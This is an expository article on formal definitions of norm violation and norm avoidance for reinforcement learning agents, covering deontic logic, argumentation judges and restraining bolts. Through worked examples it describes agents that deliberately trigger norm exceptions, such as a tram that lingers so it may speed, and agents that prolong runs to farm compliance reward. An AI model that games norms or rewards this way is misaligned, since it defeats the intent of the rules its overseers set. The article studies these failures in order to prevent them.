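# Formal definitions of norm violation and norm avoidance for reinforcement learning agents

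## What are norms, and how does a reinforcement learning agent meet them?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and over many attempts learns which actions earn the most reward. A norm is a rule about how one ought to behave. Some norms are legal, such as traffic laws, and others are social or ethical, such as the custom of queuing or the duty to help an injured person. In the field of normative reinforcement learning, researchers try to train agents that do their jobs while following the norms that apply where they work.

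Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that reinforcement learning agents put high reward above everything else, so it is not unusual for them to learn behaviour that breaks human norms. Researchers have responded with penalties for violations and with supervising programs that remove forbidden actions from the agent's options. But many norms have exceptions, and neither response stops an agent from bringing about an exception and then doing what the norm was meant to prevent, because this does not violate the norm. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*. Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), defines it formally and tests ways of preventing it.

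One example in the thesis is a self-driving tram that must not exceed the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. Its goal is to reach the next stop on schedule, but it also earns more when it carries more passengers, which gives it a reason to linger at a stop.

### The tram as a Markov decision process

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has four parts:

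- a set of states, S, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- for each state s, a set A(s) of actions open to the agent there;
- a probability P(s, a, s') that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s';
- a reward R(s, a, s') for that step.

A transition, written (s, a, s'), is one step in which the agent takes action a in state s and moves to state s'. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached it.

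A labelled Markov decision process adds a function L, which assigns each state the set of facts true in it. Norms need these labels because a rule about red lights or late trams can be applied to a state only if its label records that the light is red or the tram is late.

The tram example needs very few states. At the stop, the tram can leave on time or wait for more passengers and leave late. It then moves to a state on the line, which is labelled "late" if the tram left late. There it can obey the speed limit or break it, so there are four possible plans. Alcaraz gives no numbers for the tram, so the returns here are illustrative.

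| Plan | Return | Next stop reached on schedule? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, obey the limit | 10 | Yes |
| Leave on time, speed | 12 | Yes |
| Wait for more passengers, then speed | 14 | Yes |
| Wait for more passengers, then obey the limit | 4 | No |

The last plan earns some reward because the extra passengers still pay, but it misses the goal. The missed goal can't be identified from the reward alone, because a return of 4 is just a smaller number than 10. If the designer wants to treat arrival on schedule as an objective in its own right, the model has to record it separately.

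Labels attach to states, so they can miss violations of the many norms that concern actions, such as a norm about speeding. In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni give the example of a ban on drinking while driving. Being in a state labelled "driving" does not violate the ban, but taking a drink in that state does. Detecting such violations requires examining the whole transition, including the action.

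### How the agent learns

A policy, written π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Designers often discount later rewards with a factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return from the present step onwards is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A small γ makes the agent short-sighted. With γ = 1 every reward counts in full, which is safe when the process is certain to end. Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, call such tasks episodic because the interaction breaks into episodes that each finish in a terminal state. One tram episode runs from one stop to the next. If the whole reward comes on arrival and the first step earns nothing, then with γ = 0.9 the four plans are worth 9, 10.8, 12.6 and 3.6 at the departure stop. They rank in the same order as with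 γ = 1, so γ = 1 will do.

The agent does not start out knowing the probabilities or the rewards. In Q-learning, the method on which Alcaraz builds, it keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. This table is its Q-function. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each transition the agent corrects one entry:

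Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. The expression in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which combines the reward just received with the best estimate for the state just reached. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap the agent closes in each update.

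In this example, α = 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the tram tries waiting and then speeding on each trip. On the first trip, waiting earns nothing and leads to a state whose estimates are still 0, so Q(stop, wait) stays at 0. Speeding earns 14, so Q(late, speed) rises to 7. On the second trip, Q(stop, wait) rises to 3.5, because the state it leads to now has an estimate of 7, and Q(late, speed) rises to 10.5. With more trips, both entries approach 14. The updates pass the value of speeding back to the decision to wait, so the agent comes to prefer an action that earns nothing in itself.

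The agent also has to explore, typically by choosing actions at random some of the time, or it would never discover plans that look poor at first. Once the estimates have settled, it takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. When an environment has too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the Q-values instead. The update also works for signals other than reward, so an agent can keep a second Q-function that estimates the violations it should expect.

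### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

In deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, O*p* means "*p* is obligatory", F*p* means "*p* is forbidden" and P*p* means "*p* is permitted". Prohibition and permission can both be defined in terms of obligation. Something is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory, so F*p* is O¬*p*, where ¬ means "not". It is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory, so P*p* is ¬O¬*p*. Most norms hold only under some condition, such as the duty to stop when the light is red. These are written O(*p* | *q*), which means "*p* is obligatory when *q*".

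Permission can be weak or strong. Weak permission, as defined above, is the absence of a prohibition. Strong permission, which the tram example relies on, explicitly allows an exception to an obligation or prohibition that would otherwise hold. An agent cannot violate either kind of permission, so a late tram that keeps to the limit has broken no rule.

The tram's norm therefore combines a prohibition, F(speeding), with a strong permission, P(speeding | late). One could also write the exception into the condition of a single norm, F(speeding | not late). Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni describe this kind of rewriting for formal languages that cannot express exceptions. They consider it possible but tedious, since one must foresee every exception when writing the norm.

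Both versions forbid the same conduct, but they describe the late tram differently. No rule about speed applies to it under the single norm, whereas in the two-part version the rule is in place and an exception has lifted it, so speeding neither complies with the norm nor violates it. Alcaraz separates the exception from the condition that triggers the norm. A definition of norm avoidance needs that separation because it has to identify when an exception took effect.

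### Norms that say what counts as what

Obligations, prohibitions and permissions are regulative norms, which govern conduct. Constitutive norms define the terms that appear in regulative norms. The philosopher John Searle gave constitutive norms their standard form, "X counts as Y in context C". In *Human Social Reality and Language*, he explains that such rules create the activity they govern. Moving a knight to a certain square counts as check only because the rules of chess exist. Constitutive rules can also build on one another. Certain noises count as an English sentence, some sentences count as promises, some promises count as contracts, and entering a certain kind of contract counts as getting married.

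Searle calls a fact that holds without any such rule a brute fact, and one that depends on a rule an institutional fact. In Alcaraz's example, someone takes an item from a shop and leaves without paying, which is a brute fact. Whether this counts as theft, an institutional fact, depends on context, because it does not count as theft if the person is the shop's manager.

An agent's sensors provide something close to brute facts, so if a designer writes only regulative norms, they may never apply. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) gives the example of an agent that has opened a certain file and is prohibited from violating patient privacy. The prohibition doesn't mention files, so the violation can be detected only with a further, constitutive norm, which states that opening this file counts as violating patient privacy. Neufeld therefore defines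 a normative system as a set of constitutive norms, a set of regulative norms and a mechanism for resolving conflicts between them.

Whether the tram is "late" is an institutional fact, because a rule fixes how far behind the timetable it must be to count as late. The same rule determines when the exception to the speed limit applies, so the tram can qualify for the exception by standing still for long enough.

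### Why a norm is not a hard constraint

Shielding is one existing method for keeping a learning agent within bounds. The designer specifies behaviour that should not occur, and a filter between the agent and its environment prevents it. In one form, the filter lets the agent choose only from safe actions, and in another it monitors the agent's choices and corrects the unsafe ones.

Norms do not fit this pattern well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) states, "Obligations can be violated, and impermissible things do happen." Norms still apply after a violation, and some obligations come into force only because someone has broken another, such as the duty to pay for damage one should not have caused. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations, and a system that treats violation as impossible cannot represent them.

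Norms can also conflict, as when a person promises one friend to attend a meeting and another friend to stay away. Standard deontic logic treats the two resulting obligations as a contradiction, and if we drop only the axiom that rules out conflicts, they imply that everything is obligatory. A shield with two such constraints would leave the agent no permitted action. People usually manage by letting one duty take precedence, as in the encyclopedia's example of a parent who clearly should miss a lunch appointment to help a choking child. Neufeld and colleagues, who test their agents in the arcade game Pac-Man, conclude that a formal language for conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations has to allow for some violations.

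Many sensible norms would be unworkable without exceptions. In the lunch example, the emergency creates an exception, so the general duty to keep appointments still exists but does not bind the parent that day. Alcaraz gives the example of an autonomous car, which should stay off the pavement but may have to drive onto it to let a fire engine pass.

However, an agent that maximises reward can aim to trigger a norm's exceptions. Plain constraints have no exceptions, so Alcaraz holds that norm avoidance is not an issue in the broader field of safe reinforcement learning, which typically deals with such constraints.

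### What the tram chooses

Suppose an agent first discards every plan that contains a violation and then picks the remaining plan with the highest return. It discards the plan of leaving on time and speeding, which has a return of 12, because the tram would be speeding while on schedule. The remaining plans have returns of 10, 14 and 4, so the agent picks the one with 14, in which the tram waits for more passengers and then speeds.

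An agent with no norms would also pick the plan worth 14. If waiting were impossible, the norm would matter, since an agent that cared only about reward would pick the plan worth 12 and one that avoided violations would pick the plan worth 10. When waiting is possible, the speed limit does not change the agent's choice, and the tram speeds on every trip. A heavier penalty for violations would not help. It would further lower the value of the plan worth 12 but not that of the plan worth 14, which contains no violation.

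The agent can learn this behaviour without understanding the norm or planning a way round it. Waiting leads to a state in which speeding carries no penalty, and Q-learning passes the value of that state back to the decision at the stop.

It also isn't obvious from the late state alone that anything has gone wrong. The tram is behind schedule, the norm allows it to speed, and it will miss its goal if it obeys the limit. A tram delayed for five minutes by a lorry on the track could be in the same state with the same options, and the exception is meant for such cases. But the first tram could have left the stop on time, kept to the limit and arrived on schedule for a return of 10. The problem is to say what is wrong with choosing 14, and to define it in terms of states and transitions so that the definition covers this tram but not the one delayed by the lorry.

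## When does a state transition violate a norm, and when is non-compliance excused?

Alcaraz distinguishes failing to comply with a norm from violating it, although everyday speech treats them as the same. The late tram that speeds does not comply with the limit, but the exception excuses it, so it does not violate the norm. Norm avoidance occurs among these excused failures, which the terms "complied" and "violated" alone cannot describe.

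### Four definitions

The definitions refer to a knowledge base, which holds the facts that a supervising program has about the agent's situation, together with whatever follows from them. In the tram's case it contains the labels of the current state and the rule that defines lateness. For a norm with a trigger *q* and an exception *e*, Definitions 3 to 6 of the thesis come to this:

- Defeated norm: a norm O*p* is defeated when another norm, P(¬*p* | *e*), creates an exception to it and *e* follows from the knowledge base. For a prohibition F*p*, the exception comes from a permission P(*p* | *e*).
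- Activated norm: a norm O(*p* | *q*) is activated when *q* follows from the knowledge base.
- Compliance: the agent does not comply with O*p* if *p* does not follow from the knowledge base, and it does not comply with F*p* if *p* does follow. Exceptions make no difference here.
- Violation: the agent violates a norm if it does not comply with it and the norm is not defeated.

Alcaraz notes that the more standard definition treats all non-compliance as violation. The thesis is a little imprecise about prohibitions. Under the last clause of its definition of violation, the agent violates F*p* whenever *p* holds. Taken literally, this would make the late tram's speeding a violation, but the rest of the thesis follows the rule in the list above.

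Alcaraz writes a norm with exception *e* as (not *e*) → O*p*. Here "not" is weaker than logical ¬, because "not *e*" holds whenever *e* does not follow from the knowledge base, even if nobody has shown *e* to be false. A tram whose clock has failed therefore gets no exception, since there is no evidence that it is late.

When information is missing, compliance can depend on whether a norm is worded as a prohibition or an obligation. Suppose the speedometer has failed, so that neither "speeding" nor "not speeding" follows from the knowledge base. The tram then complies with F(speeding), because "speeding" does not follow, but it does not comply with O(¬speeding), because "not speeding" does not follow either. Deontic logic normally treats these as the same norm. A designer who uses the definitions therefore has to choose the wording deliberately, or make sure that the sensors always provide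 enough information to tell whether the tram is speeding.

Alcaraz also gives each norm a status, which can be non-activated, activated, non-defeated or defeated. These values overlap, since an activated norm is always either defeated or non-defeated. For example, the ban on stopping on the road, F(stop | on road), is non-activated for a car in a car park. When the car drives onto the road, the ban becomes activated, and it is non-defeated as long as no exception applies. If taxis may stop to pick up passengers, the ban is defeated for a taxi on the road. A taxi in a car park still meets the condition for the exception, but the ban counts as non-activated because that value takes priority.

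### Turning the definitions into numbers

A learning agent needs numbers, so Alcaraz adds functions to the Markov decision process. Each takes a transition (s, a, s') and a norm n:

- C(s, a, s', n) is 0 if the agent complies with n in that transition and −1 if it does not.
- D(s, a, s', n) is 0 if n is not defeated and −1 if it is.
- V(s, a, s', n) is min(0, C − D), where C and D have their values for the same transition and norm.

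V is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The numbers are negative because the agent maximises, so the best available score for violations is 0. For the step in which the tram drives to the next stop, the four plans give every combination of C and D:

| Plan | C | D | C − D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, obey the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave on time, speed | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wait for more passengers, then speed | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
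| Wait for more passengers, then obey the limit | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Subtracting D cancels the non-compliance of the tram that waited and then sped. The minimum changes the result only in the last row, where the tram keeps to a limit that no longer binds it. Without the minimum, V would be +1 there. Since Alcaraz adds up the expected violations of all the norms, that +1 could offset the violation of another norm and bring the total to 0.

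Waiting at the stop is also a transition. It breaks no speed rule, so C is 0, and it makes the tram late, so D is −1 and V is 0. The plan worth 14 therefore contains no violation at either step.

Whether the exception applies can depend on which state is checked. The late tram makes up its delay by speeding, so the state it reaches is no longer labelled "late". If D depended only on that state, the norm would count as non-defeated and the speeding as a violation. Because D takes the whole transition as input, a designer can check for lateness in the state where the transition began. In the test environments, Alcaraz avoids the problem by stipulating that once an exception has defeated a norm, the norm stays defeated in every later state.

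Three of the four plans have V = 0, so V alone cannot distinguish a tram that obeys the limit from one that uses the exception. C and D together can, but both equal −1 for the tram that waited for passengers and for one that a lorry delayed. The speeding step itself is not enough to tell these two trams apart, so a definition of norm avoidance must also consider other steps, including ones the agent could have taken instead.

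### How arguments defeat a norm

To compute D, a program has to determine whether an exception applies, and exceptions can have exceptions. For example, taxis may stop on the road, but perhaps not on a motorway. Alcaraz handles this with abstract argumentation, a method that Phan Minh Dung introduced in the 1990s. It records only which argument attacks which, and ignores what the arguments are about.

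The arguments come from models of stakeholders, such as a taxi company and the police. After each action, a component called the judge examines the state that the agent has reached and checks the norms one at a time:

1. It extracts the facts that hold in the state, such as "stopped" and "on the road".
2. It applies the stakeholders' constitutive norms, which turn facts into arguments. For example, a car park within 40 metres that has at least ten free spaces counts as a nearby parking spot.
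3. It pools the stakeholders' arguments about the norm. The norm itself is one of the arguments.
4. It works out which arguments to accept. If it accepts the norm and the agent has not complied with it, the judge returns −1. Otherwise it returns 0.

For the last step, Alcaraz recommends the grounded extension. To find it, the program accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts any argument whose attackers are all rejected, and repeats the process until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension.

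In Dung's formal definition, a set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks all of that argument's attackers. A set is complete if none of its members attack one another and it contains exactly the arguments it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete set. There is always exactly one, and a program can find it in polynomial time, which is useful when the judge has to run after every action.

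In Alcaraz's example, an autonomous taxi has stopped on a city road. The taxi company's model contains the argument "the vehicle is a taxi", which attacks the ban on stopping, and the argument "not in service", which attacks the taxi argument. The police model contains two more attacks on the taxi argument, one for when a parking spot is nearby and one for when the road is high-speed.

If the taxi is in service and there is nowhere to park, nothing attacks the taxi argument, so the judge accepts it and rejects the ban. The taxi has not complied with the ban, but the ban is defeated, so C and D are both −1 and V is 0. If there is an almost empty car park beside the road, nothing attacks "parking spot near", so the judge accepts it and rejects the taxi argument. The ban then has no attacker left, so the judge accepts it. In argumentation terms, the parking spot has reinstated the ban, so D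 is now 0 and V is −1.

When two arguments attack each other and nothing else decides between them, the grounded extension contains neither. Alcaraz lets the designer rank the stakeholders, so the judge can drop the lower-ranked side's attack. If the norm is still undecided, the judge treats it as rejected and reports no violation. This default favours the agent, which a designer might not want for a norm that protects people from harm.

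A human operator can bypass the arguments by switching a norm on or off for the next state. Alcaraz points out that an intruder could do the same, and suggests excluding the more sensitive norms from this override.

Reinstatement seems right for the taxi, but logicians do not accept it for every kind of obligation. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, give an example where it works: one should not kill, one should if it is necessary in self-defence, and one should not if the attacker is weak. When the attacker is weak, the original prohibition applies again. They also report an argument that reinstatement fails for obligations under uncertainty. A designer who uses the grounded extension cannot choose which norms are reinstated, because a norm always comes back once the judge has rejected everything that attacks it.

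A designer could try to close the tram's loophole through reinstatement, by adding an argument "the tram waited by choice" that attacks "the tram is late". The state would then have to record why the tram is late, and someone would have to anticipate the loophole. Alcaraz doubts that more careful drafting is a realistic remedy, because conceptual flaws such as integer overflow and biased data have often gone unnoticed in the history of computer science.

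### Contrary-to-duty obligations are not exceptions

Contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply only once someone has broken another norm, are easy to mistake for exceptions to that norm. They have puzzled philosophers since at least 1963, when Roderick Chisholm was one of the first to address the problem, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*.

A later version, by James Forrester, has two rules: one must not kill, but if one does kill, one must do it gently. These rules are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, although most people find them consistent. If Smith is going to kill Jones, the second rule obliges him to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, and in this logic whatever an obligatory act implies is also obligatory. Smith therefore ought to kill Jones, which contradicts the first rule.

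Some logicians proposed to remove the contradiction by letting the second rule suspend the first, as an exception would. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, reject this. They illustrate the mistake with regulations for holiday cottages, which they had introduced in earlier work:

1. Fences are forbidden.
2. Any fence that does go up must be white.
3. A cottage by the sea may have a fence.

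An owner by the sea who puts up a fence does not violate rule 1, because rule 3 is an exception to it. An inland owner with a white fence obeys rule 2 but still violates rule 1, because rule 2 does not defeat rule 1. The inland owner therefore has to pay any fine for the violation.

The functions C, D and V give the same result when the designer has set up the exceptions correctly. For rule 1, the owner by the sea has C = −1 and D = −1, so V = 0. The inland owner has C = −1 and D = 0, so V = −1. If the inland owner's fence were red, it would also violate rule 2. But if the designer had entered rule 2 as an argument that attacks rule 1, putting up a white fence would set D to −1 and V to 0. The white fence would then both break rule 1 and excuse the violation, and an agent trained on these values would learn that putting one up carries no penalty.

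This mistake is easy to make because many systems let a specific rule override a general one. In Parent and van der Torre's example, one ought not to eat with one's fingers, but one ought to if the dish is asparagus, and the asparagus rule takes priority because it is more specific. The rule about white fences is also more specific than the ban on fences and conflicts with it, so a program that checks only for specificity and conflict would treat it as an exception.

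Parent and van der Torre describe a further condition that prevents this. A specific rule can override a general one only if its own condition is compatible with obeying the general rule. In their version of the cottage regulations, dog owners ought to have a white fence. This rule can override the ban on fences, because someone can own a dog and have no fence. The rule that any fence must be white cannot override the ban, because it applies only to people who have a fence and so already violate the ban. The tram's exception meets the condition, because a late tram can still keep to the speed limit. A rule that a speeding tram must sound its bell would not meet it, because a speeding tram is already over the limit.

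The test identifies a genuine exception, but an agent can still exploit one by deliberately making its condition true. For example, an owner who wants a fence cannot move the cottage to the sea, but can easily buy a dog to make the fence permissible.

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), by contrast, base a proof system on the idea that contrary-to-duty obligations are a special kind of normative exception, and add a connective for obligations that repair a breach. This approach would not fit Alcaraz's functions, because a defeated norm produces no violations in them, so a designer who wants to count violations with V has to keep contrary-to-duty obligations out of D.

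### Cancelled and outweighed duties

van der Torre and Tan (1995), in *Cancelling and overshadowing*, distinguish two ways in which an obligation can give way. Other obligations can cancel it, as when the rule about asparagus displaces the rule about fingers. A violation can overshadow it, in which case the obligation no longer guides what to do next but is still in force. The ban on fences is cancelled for the dog owner and overshadowed for the inland owner who has already built one. In Tan and van der Torre (1995), in *DefDiode*, the two have separate rankings of situations, one by how ideal they are, for reasoning about violations, and one by how normal they are, for reasoning about exceptions.

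Many real cases fall between these two. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that someone who rightly breaks a promise to a friend in order to prevent a disaster still has a duty to keep it. Ross called this a prima facie duty, meaning one that is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The person should then follow the weightier duty, but the duty to keep the promise remains, which is why they might owe the friend an apology. Under a true exception, such as the one for a fence by the sea, the owner has nothing to explain or apologise for.

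Alcaraz notes that O*p* and P(¬*p* | *q*) can be read together in two ways. If *q* is an exception, failing to do *p* violates nothing when *q* holds. If O*p* is a prima facie duty, doing *p* is still best when *q* holds, and failing to do so counts as one violation. The thesis's definitions follow the first reading because they rewrite every such permission as an exception.

This choice matters a great deal for the tram. The table below shows the number of violations for each plan, counted in three ways. In the first, lateness is a true exception to the speed limit. In the second, the limit still applies to a late tram, so all speeding counts as a violation. The third keeps that rule and adds a duty to arrive on schedule, with a weight of 2 so that it outweighs the speed limit. Alcaraz's architecture allows such weights, but the tram in the thesis has no duty to arrive on schedule.

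| Plan | Return | Lateness is an exception | Limit stays in force | Limit stays in force, but punctuality outweighs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, obey the limit | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave on time, speed | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then speed | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, then obey the limit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

If lateness is an exception, an agent that first minimises violations and then maximises its return picks the plan worth 14. Under the other two counts, it leaves on time and obeys the limit for a return of 10, so it no longer benefits from waiting.

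The two counts differ for a tram that a lorry has delayed and that can now only speed or obey the limit. If speeding is a violation and nothing outweighs it, this tram obeys the limit and arrives late, so the permission to speed has no effect. If punctuality outweighs the limit, speeding scores 1 and obeying scores 2, so the tram speeds. Under the third count, then, both trams behave as one would wish, since the tram that can leave on time does so and the tram delayed through no fault of its own makes up the lost time.

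Parent and van der Torre discuss a general principle with the same effect, which they call Forbidden Conflict. Someone who has a duty ought not to bring about circumstances in which a conflicting duty would arise. In their example, a woman has promised to attend a birthday party but does not want to go. Before leaving home, she does something that might cause a disaster, such as leaving the coffee machine on, and during the party she uses the danger as an excuse to go home. Under the principle, she already did wrong by leaving the machine on. They report an argument that the principle holds for prima facie duties but not for obligations in general.

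Treating every exception as an outweighed duty fails for plain permissions. The owner by the sea has no duty to put up a fence, so nothing would outweigh rule 1, and an agent building cottages would never fence one by the sea, even though the rules allow it. The third count for the tram works only because somebody supplied a duty of punctuality and chose its weight. This count also records a violation when the delayed tram does what it ought to do, which would be unfair if an operator used the count to decide on fines.

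The designer therefore has to know whether each permission removes the duty or merely outweighs it. Alcaraz's methods cannot distinguish the two cases, because D is −1 in both and the subtraction in V then excuses the agent completely. The thesis lists this as the first challenge for further research. Alcaraz believes it cannot easily be solved at the computational level without more expert knowledge than these methods use, and suggests studying the agent's intentions at the symbolic level instead.

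## How are violations defined over whole runs, and how do agents learn to minimise them?

Alcaraz's function V is defined on single transitions. That works for a speed limit, but many norms have deadlines. For example, if a tram must stop at the depot before midnight, it breaks the rule at midnight only if it has not already stopped there, which can't be determined from the midnight transition alone. For such norms, a definition of violation has to cover a sequence of transitions, and the agent needs some memory of what it has done.

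### Formulas that describe violations

A group at TU Wien in Vienna writes these definitions in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the version for finite runs, a formula is true or false of a trace, which lists the facts that hold at each step of a run. Three operators matter here:

- ◇*p* means that *p* holds now or at some later step.
- □*p* means that *p* holds now and at every later step.
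- *p* U *q* means that *q* holds at some step and *p* holds at every step before it.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives each norm a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent violates the norm. The form of this formula depends on the timing of the obligation. In the table, *q* is the trigger and *d* is the deadline. The tram examples are illustrative.

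| Obligation | What it asks | Violation specification | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctual | Do *p* whenever *q* holds | ◇(*q* ∧ ¬*p*) | Stop when the light is red |
| Achievement | After *q*, do *p* at least once before *d* | ◇(*q* ∧ (¬*p* U *d*)) | After a passenger rings, open the doors before the end of the line |
| Maintenance | After *q*, keep *p* true until *d* | ◇(*q* ∧ (¬*d* U ¬*p*)) | After departure, keep the doors shut until the next stop |

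Under these formulas, an agent with an achievement obligation is too late if it does *p* only at the step when the deadline arrives, and an agent with a maintenance obligation must still be doing *p* at that step. The formulas can also include actions, which the trace records alongside each state's labels, so the violation specification for a ban on speeding is ◇speeding.

### From a formula to an automaton

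The group tests its methods in a game called Travelling Merchant. A merchant crosses a map, collects wood from trees and ore from rocks, and sells them at a market on the far side. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, where the merchant can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape. One norm requires the merchant, once it has been at home, to visit the market before sunset. This is an achievement obligation with the violation specification

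◇(at home ∧ (¬at market U sundown))

A program can translate any formula of this logic into a deterministic finite automaton. This is a simple machine that reads the trace one step at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. It is in a final state exactly when the formula is true of the trace so far. The merchant's formula needs three states:

| State | Meaning | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | No visit is due | To q₁ if the merchant is at home and the sun is up; to q₂ if it is at home and the sun is down; otherwise stays |
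| q₁ | A visit is due | To q₀ if the merchant is at the market and the sun is up; to q₂ if the sun is down; otherwise stays |
| q₂ (final) | The merchant has violated the norm | Stays |

The automaton starts in q₀. If the merchant is at home, then on the road, then at the market, and then the sun sets, the automaton passes through q₁, q₁, q₀ and q₀, so there is no violation. If the sun sets while the merchant is still on the road, it passes through q₁, q₁ and q₂. This norm requires no memory beyond the automaton's current state.

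### Why one formula cannot express an obligation

A temporal formula is true or false of a run. An obligation specifies how a run ought to go, so a run that violates it does not make it false. Neufeld and her co-authors therefore hold that a formula of this logic can describe the runs that comply with an obligation or the runs that violate it, but cannot express the obligation itself.

The difference has practical effects when a designer combines several norms in one formula and trains the agent to make it true. Suppose the merchant must stay out of dangerous areas but, if bandits attack it in one, must hand over its goods. The combined formula is

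□¬danger ∧ □((danger ∧ attacked) → hand over)

If the merchant never enters a dangerous area, the second part is automatically true. If it enters one, the first part is false, so the whole formula is false whatever the merchant does next. The duty to hand over the goods therefore never affects what the agent learns. Conflicting norms cause a worse problem, because no run makes their combined formula true.

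Giving each violation its own specification and penalty solves both problems. A merchant that enters a dangerous area and fights incurs two penalties, but only the first if it hands over its goods instead. The approach follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson's 1958 proposal to treat an obligation as something whose breach necessarily brings a sanction.

### Normative restraining bolts

Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in 2019 as a tool for safe reinforcement learning, and named it after a device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*. Their bolt pays the agent a reward for satisfying a formula. The normative restraining bolt of Neufeld and colleagues instead charges a penalty rᵢ whenever the agent satisfies a violation specification φᵢ. It changes the labelled Markov decision process as follows:

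1. Each formula φᵢ becomes an automaton.
2. A state of the new process is a list (q₁, …, qₙ, s), which contains the current state of every automaton as well as the state s of the environment.
3. At each step, every automaton reads the labels of s and the agent's action, and moves.
4. The agent receives its usual reward minus rᵢ for each automaton that has just reached a final state.
5. Those automata then reset.

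Step 2 makes "on the road with a visit due" and "on the road with no visit due" different states. The penalty now depends only on the current state and action, so ordinary Q-learning works. The best policy for the new process is also the best policy for the original one with the penalties included.

The resets let the automata register repeated violations. An automaton for a punctual or achievement obligation returns to its initial state. One for a maintenance obligation returns to the state it has just left, because the obligation is still in force and the agent could violate it again at the next step. In one test, the merchant had to cross one dangerous area but could choose whether to enter a second. It handed over its goods in the first and avoided the second. Without resets, its penalty after the first violation would have been the same whether or not it entered the second area, so it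 would have had no reason to stay out.

Kasenberg and Scheutz had already combined a decision process with automata for norms in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), to look for a policy that satisfies a set of norms at the lowest violation cost. Their method requires the transition probabilities in advance, whereas an agent with a restraining bolt can learn by trial and error.

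To allow an exception, the designer adds a second formula with a bonus that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant receives a penalty of 100 for taking wood and a bonus of 100 if it is carrying no wood at the time, and it learns to take wood exactly once. The second formula repeats the conditions of the first, so the merchant can earn the bonus only at a step where it also receives the penalty. The bonus therefore cannot offset a violation of another norm.

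This arrangement leaves the tram's loophole open. In the table below, the first bolt deducts 5 for speeding and gives back 5 if the tram is late. The second also deducts 5 if ◇(linger ∧ ◇speeding) is true, meaning that the tram waits by choice and speeds at some later step.

| Plan | Return | With the first bolt | With the second bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave on time, obey the limit | 10 | 10 | 10 |
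| Leave on time, speed | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Wait for more passengers, then speed | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Wait for more passengers, then obey the limit | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With the first restraining bolt, the tram still waits and then speeds. With the second, it leaves on time and obeys the limit, while a tram delayed by a lorry receives no extra penalty for speeding. A temporal formula can therefore distinguish a tram that chooses to wait from one that is held up. Like the repair through reinstatement, though, it works only if somebody has foreseen that the tram might wait and then speed.

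### Agents that prolong the run

The original restraining bolt fails for conditional norms because an agent rewarded for compliance also collects the reward at every step at which the norm is not activated. The compliance formula for O(*p* | *q*) is □(*q* → *p*), and *q* → *p* is true whenever *q* is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, gives the example of a car that earns a reward for obeying the rule to stop for pedestrians at a crossing. The car also earns the reward when there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to put off reaching its destination.

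Neufeld and colleagues prove that in some environments no size of reward prevents this. In their example, the merchant is under attack in a dangerous area, and a norm forbids it to take wood. It earns 50 points for each resource it collects, 100 for each one it sells, and a reward r for every step that does not violate the norm. They compare three plans:

| Plan | Value with discount factor γ |
|---|---|
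| Fight, collect only ore and sell it | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Fight, collect ore and wood and sell both | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴ |
| Keep trying in vain to escape, and lose 50 points after 15 attempts | r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

The first plan beats the second only if r > 50 + 100γ⁶, which is 103.1 when γ = 0.9. But it beats the third only if r < 60.0, because the third earns r for five more steps. No value of r meets both conditions. A different γ might help, but the designer may already have tuned γ to the agent's main task.

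Penalising violations removes the contradiction. The terms in r then disappear from the values of the first and third plans, which are about 75.4 and −10.3. The value of the second plan still includes −rγ⁴, so any penalty above 103.1 makes the first plan best.

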